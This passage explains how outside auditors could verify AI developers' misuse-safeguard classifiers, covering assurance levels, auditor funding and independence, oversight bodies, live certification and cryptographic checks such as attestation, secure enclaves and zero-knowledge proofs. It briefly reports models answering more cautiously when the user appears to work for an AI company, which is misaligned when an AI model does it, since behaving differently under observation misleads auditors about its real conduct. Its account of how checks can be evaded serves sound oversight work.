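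An AAL-3 auditor could examine all ten products and watch for changes over several years. It might find that the classifier caught at least 95% of test requests all year, except for nine days in March when an engineer raised the threshold. Someone other than the developer would have to pay for the audit. The auditor would still depend on the monitoring system, so a developer that secretly altered the system's records could hide those nine days.

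AAL-4 is for cases where the company might go to great lengths to cheat. Hardware checks would confirm which classifier was running, and several independently chosen teams would make unannounced inspections and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues borrow this standard from arms control and suggest that countries such as the United States and China may eventually need it to verify an agreement on AI safety. AAL-4 seems excessive for an ordinary product claim, but less so if a classifier is the only thing stopping people from using a model to build a biological weapon.

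Even at AAL-4, the 95% would apply only to requests like the ones the auditor tested.

### Who pays and who chooses

When a company chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to keep the company happy. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors failed to expose huge accounting frauds, as a warning against auditors that depend on a few large clients. Illinois will require that the auditor's fee not depend on the result, but this only partly solves the problem because the auditor may still want next year's contract.

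Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of their annual fees. This limit would be hard to apply to frontier AI because there are so few developers. An auditor whose only clients were five developers paying equal fees would get 20% of its fees from each. It could reduce that share by taking on other kinds of work, but consulting for the same developers would create a new conflict of interest.

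The paper lists insurers, a fund run by a regulator, business customers in high-risk industries, and a levy on AI developers as other possible sources of money. It doesn't recommend one because there is little evidence about how well they work, but it calls for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

Insurers have good reason to want accurate audits because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. However, some have started to exclude harm caused by AI from their policies, which leaves them little financial reason to investigate it. The paper predicts that insurance will work better for everyday business risks than for the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. Insurers are therefore a more promising source of funding for audits of safeguards against fraud than for audits of safeguards against biological weapons.

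A levy seems better suited to severe misuse, and developers could afford it. A $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold in the state laws. But a levy wouldn't achieve much if each developer could still choose the most lenient auditor, so whoever runs the fund should also assign the auditors. Developers might legitimately object that an assigned auditor who also works for their competitors could pass on secrets, which would justify strict confidentiality rules and a right to challenge a particular auditor, but not a free choice of auditor.

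### Too few auditors

Brundage and colleagues estimate that, at the end of 2025, probably only a few hundred people worked full-time at specialist organisations that assess frontier AI safety. METR had 21 to 50 employees, Apollo had about 15 to 20, and AISI had more than 100 technical staff.

One audit can require many different skills. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes him as saying that a role missing from the audit team "can't be audited". For a biology classifier, the team could need a biologist to check the policy, a machine-learning specialist to check the training, a security engineer to examine the logs, and someone who can tell whether managers followed their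 own rules.

Few organisations have all the specialists an audit needs, so Brundage and colleagues want a lead auditor to hire them and take responsibility for the whole result. Because dividing the work can leave nobody feeling responsible for a mistake, they suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing.

The paper also proposes a tiered accreditation programme with separate qualifications in subjects such as biosecurity. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work, and university researchers could train as auditors. Many experts own shares in AI companies. The paper would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, but would let other team members take part if they disclosed their holdings. This compromise is reasonable while experts are scarce, but it would be hard to defend as a permanent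 rule.

Auditors may also avoid the riskiest models for fear of lawsuits. A developer could sue over an honest but damaging report, and auditors usually have much less money than developers. This is one reason the paper proposes safe harbours that cover auditors as well as independent researchers.

A law that suddenly required every developer to have a deep audit could make audits worse. Brundage warns that auditors could produce huge numbers of poor audits to meet unrealistic deadlines and make a profit. Governments could build up auditing capacity more gradually by requiring audits first for AI systems they buy for health care and defence, but this would miss developers that don't sell to governments.

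### Missing standards and the danger of checklists

There is not yet a widely accepted standard for how much recall a weapons classifier should have. Brundage and colleagues found that companies' claims about their safeguards were often too vague to verify.

AEF-1, the standard for evaluators' working conditions, is only a partial solution. Brundage, whose colleagues helped write it, calls it an early "bronze standard" and wants a much more detailed "gold standard" for audits. Another proposal is for governments to set an acceptable level of risk and let private organisations work out the best way to stay below it. For a misuse safeguard, someone would still have to translate that level of risk into a recall figure, using the same kinds of uncertain estimates as the example safety case from AISI and its collaborators.

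A precise standard may lead developers to train their classifiers to pass the required test instead of making them safer. Similarly, financial auditors have often followed procedures carefully but missed serious problems affecting the whole company.

Brundage and colleagues propose keeping the goals of an audit fixed and letting auditors change the methods. Auditors would choose their own measures and could widen an investigation when they found something suspicious. However, this would give developers more reason to look for a lenient auditor. To limit that, the paper proposes that auditors write down their questions, measures and pass marks before they see any results, and that an oversight body send a second team to repeat some audits with the same access. If two teams often reached different conclusions from the same evidence, the standard would need to be more precise.

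Auditors also need to talk to staff to judge safeguards well. Chiodo told Krywko that giving auditors a million documents has the same effect as giving them nothing, because they can't get anything done. But auditors who spend months with a company's staff may become reluctant to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called embedding auditors alongside employees a "recipe for cultural capture". Auditors could keep the interviews and reduce this risk by having people who weren't on site review the evidence and the draft report.

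The model's behaviour may also change when an auditor is using it. In August 2026, Transluce reported that models' answers varied with who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but the answers were more cautious when the user appeared to work for an AI company. An audit could therefore make refusal training look better than it is. Auditors could check for this by sending half of their requests from accounts that look like ordinary customers' accounts. Chiodo recommends sampling a model's behaviour when it shows no sign of detecting that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that randomly sampling conversations doesn't help auditors anticipate new problems.

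### Audits that go out of date

Audit findings can go out of date quickly, since a developer can retrain a classifier the day after an audit. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) say that tests of models and classifiers go out of date fastest because jailbreaks and models keep changing. Findings about logging and access controls last longer, and findings about who makes decisions last longest. They also cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so an auditor who visits once a year could miss three releases.

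Different parts of a safeguard may need auditing at different intervals. An annual review may be enough to check who can change a classifier's threshold and what evidence they need to do so. The classifier itself should be tested much more often, preferably automatically.

Brundage and colleagues propose "live certification", in which a certificate lists the conditions it depends on and lapses or goes under review when one of them changes. For the classifier in the example, the conditions could be that the threshold stays at or below 0.6 and that the classifier still catches about 95% of a hidden set of requests. If the auditor sends 400 requests every week, a fall in recall to 80% would be obvious, because the number caught would drop from about 380 to about 320. A fall to 94% would mean only four fewer caught, which is well within normal random variation. The auditor would need about 3,000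 requests to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall.

Deciding which changes should suspend a certificate is difficult. If every retraining did, a developer that retrained its classifier daily would never have a valid certificate, but a developer that chose which changes to report could leave out inconvenient ones. A workable compromise would be to have the developer log every change automatically and the auditor suspend the certificate only when recall falls below an agreed minimum or someone bypasses the approval procedure.

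### Four ways to organise oversight

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to do most of the auditing, supervised by a proposed "auditor of auditors". This body would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal. The new board would set standards, inspect audits, fine auditors and withdraw their accreditation. The government would give final approval to its standards. To prevent any one group from gaining control, the board would have several sources of funding and many members from outside the AI and auditing industries. Several governments could have the power to appoint and remove members.

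In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a different kind of body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The body would be based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. Developers would provide most of its funding and, at first, would voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before release in the United States. The body would update the tests perhaps every three months and eventually write its own, which it would keep secret from developers. It could also coordinate a slowdown in AI development if the risks became serious enough.

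Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that most of the proposed watchdog's directors would be independent and that Hassabis hoped it would be operating before the end of the year. The White House accord that Google signed in September asks companies to use outside auditors but creates no body to supervise them.

A body with its own staff and secret tests could compare companies much more consistently than private auditors could. But Hassabis's plan concentrates on testing models before release. Its thirty days are about 21 working days, just over the minimum in AEF-1, and a safeguard may change many times after that. Developers would have to work with the body to fix critical weaknesses discovered later, but the plan doesn't include regular checks that a classifier is still running. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues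 call to action on AI safety* also questions why foreign companies would submit to an American body, since the only incentive Hassabis offers is access to the American market.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers a government agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block unsafe models, according to Axios. A government examiner can compel a company to cooperate and can use classified information about threats. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments could hire enough specialists or keep up with the technology, and they don't want to concentrate so much power in one institution. AISI has shown that a government can attract a strong technical team, but it is an exception, and it still relies on developers for access.

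Events in June 2026 showed the danger of using government power without an established procedure. An American export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and with no agreed rules to follow, the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call".

An internal audit function would be much easier to set up. Its staff work for the developer but report to the board of directors instead of to the managers whose work they check. Gomez and colleagues describe three options: employing the whole team, combining an internal chief auditor with outside specialists, or hiring an outside firm to do everything. They favour the second option because the company can keep its most sensitive information in-house and still bring in outside expertise. In principle, internal auditors can see everything and are present when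 a threshold changes. Brundage and colleagues don't consider them independent enough to reassure the public by themselves, since the company employs them and they normally report only to its board.

| | Oversight board | Industry standards body | Government examiner | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model | American accounting oversight board | FINRA | Federal Aviation Administration | Audit departments in listed companies |
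| Who tests the safeguard | Private auditors | The body, government laboratories and private auditors | Mostly government staff | Employees or contractors |
| Main power | Fining auditors or withdrawing their accreditation | Eventually, keeping a model off the American market | Blocking a model | Reporting problems to directors |
| Main weakness | Depends on private auditors and on developers agreeing to audits | Concentrates on the weeks before release | Needs scarce experts and could have too much power | Not independent of the company |

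Internal audit and an oversight board would work well together for misuse safeguards. Internal auditors could record every change to a classifier, and outside auditors could check those records and run their own tests. The board could then inspect the outside auditors' work. However, the board would have power only over auditors, so a law would still be needed to make developers submit to audits.

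### A fingerprint of the classifier

As in arms control, the information that would best prove a developer's claim to an auditor is often too sensitive to share. Cryptography and specialised hardware can sometimes prove a fact about a classifier without revealing the classifier itself.

The simplest tool is a cryptographic commitment, which makes later changes to a file detectable. The developer puts the classifier's weights, threshold and settings in one file and adds a long random number. It then runs the file through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters, and publishes the string with the date.

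Months later, an auditor at the developer's office can run the same calculation on the stored file. If the result matches the published string, the file hasn't changed. Raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 would produce a completely different string, and there is no known practical way to make another file that produces the original string. The string reveals nothing useful about the classifier. The random number prevents outsiders from guessing simple contents. Without it, if the file contained only a threshold, someone could find that threshold by calculating the string for every value from 0.01 to 1.00.

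An ordinary computer can quickly calculate the string for a commitment, but the commitment proves only that the developer still has the same file. The developer could keep that file in storage and run a weaker classifier for customers.

### Proof of what is running

Hardware attestation can help close that gap. The manufacturer builds a secret key into a chip and certifies that the key is genuine. When the chip starts a program, it calculates the program's fingerprint. An auditor sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip uses its key to sign the fingerprint and the number together, so the developer can't reuse an old signature. The auditor then checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the fingerprint with the developer's commitment.

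Hardware attestation can show an auditor that a particular chip is running the promised classifier, but not that every conversation passes through it. If a developer has ten servers and runs the classifier on nine of them, all nine can provide valid attestations while the tenth server's traffic goes unchecked. The auditor could detect this by having the attested program count the conversations it checks and comparing the total with billing records.

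Attestation also depends on the chip, so Brundage and colleagues recommend that AAL-4 auditors take some chips apart to look for tampering, which destroys them. A data diode lets information leave a computer but not enter it. It could send an auditor the classifier's fingerprint and the number of conversations checked each day, without giving anyone a new way to attack the developer's systems.

### A private test of a private model

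An auditor may want to keep test questions secret from the developer, while the developer wants to keep the classifier secret from the auditor. Both can use a secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, whose contents even the computer's owner can't normally read. Cai and colleagues considered these environments promising.

1. The auditor and developer agree on a short program that will run the test and report only the total score. Both inspect its code.
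2. The chip loads the program into the enclave and attests that it is the agreed version.
3. The developer sends the classifier and the auditor sends 400 requests. Both encrypt their files so that only the program in the enclave can open them.
4. The program runs the test, reports that the classifier caught, for example, 380 requests, and deletes both files.

OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tried this approach with Anthropic and AISI, using its PySyft software to run evaluations in secure enclaves on NVIDIA H100 chips. The pilot is good evidence that the basic idea works, but it used only small systems that weren't in commercial use. Brundage and colleagues don't report its running time or cost, and say the method must become much more efficient before it can handle frontier models.

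Safeguard classifiers could be ready for such tests sooner than the models they protect, because they are often much smaller and a test only has to count what they block. Probes are an exception because they read the assistant's internal computations, so the enclave would have to run the assistant too.

The secrecy also makes the results harder to investigate. A total score of 95% doesn't show whether the 20 missed requests were minor or all concerned the same dangerous chemical. If the program reported the result for each request, the auditor would learn much more, but someone could then use thousands of tests to map the classifier's weaknesses. The agreement would therefore need to limit how many tests the auditor can run and how much detail the program reports.

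### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove a statement about private data without revealing the data. To prove a classifier's score, the developer would first publish a commitment to the classifier. The auditor would then publish the test requests. This order prevents the developer from adjusting the classifier to fit the test.

The developer runs the classifier on the requests and expresses every step of the calculation as an equation. It commits to the numbers in those equations, then uses software to answer random checks on them in a form that hides the weights. If the developer had changed even one step to improve the score, the answers would almost certainly fail the checks. Anyone can verify the finished proof using the commitment, the test requests and the claimed score, so the public doesn't have to trust an auditor or a chip manufacturer to report the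 score honestly.

In this arrangement the developer sees the requests, so the auditor can't reuse them in a secret test. Publishing them would also be unwise if they contained dangerous details about weapons. An enclave is better for a reusable secret test, while a zero-knowledge proof is better when many people who distrust each other need to check the same result.

Zero-knowledge proofs are also the least practical of these methods for large models, because producing a proof takes far more computation than running the model. Brundage and colleagues say researchers are working on proofs of properties such as privacy and fairness, but the methods aren't yet efficient enough for practical use at scale. They give no measured cost. Their estimate of several million dollars a year for AAL-3 or AAL-4 covers a whole audit, so it doesn't show how much the proofs would add.

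| Method | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The classifier file hasn't changed | Whether the developer uses it |
| Hardware attestation | A certain chip is running that file | Whether all traffic goes through that chip |
| Secure enclave | The classifier got a certain score on a secret test | Whether customers get the same classifier |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed classifier got a certain score on a known test | Whether the test covers the important risks |

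A developer could use all of these methods honestly and still have a classifier that fails against a new jailbreak. If someone discovers a universal jailbreak the day after the test, the fingerprint will still match and the 95% score will still be correct for the requests tested. The proofs would help investigators identify which version was running when the attack happened. Auditors would still need skilled people to look for new attacks and a developer willing to fix what they found.

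Developers could start using commitments now because they require few resources. Brundage and colleagues point out that there has been little research on whether outsiders can reliably detect a change to a classifier through the public API. If a developer published a new fingerprint with every change to the classifier, customers would know that an earlier test result might no longer apply, and an auditor could later check that the list of fingerprints was complete.
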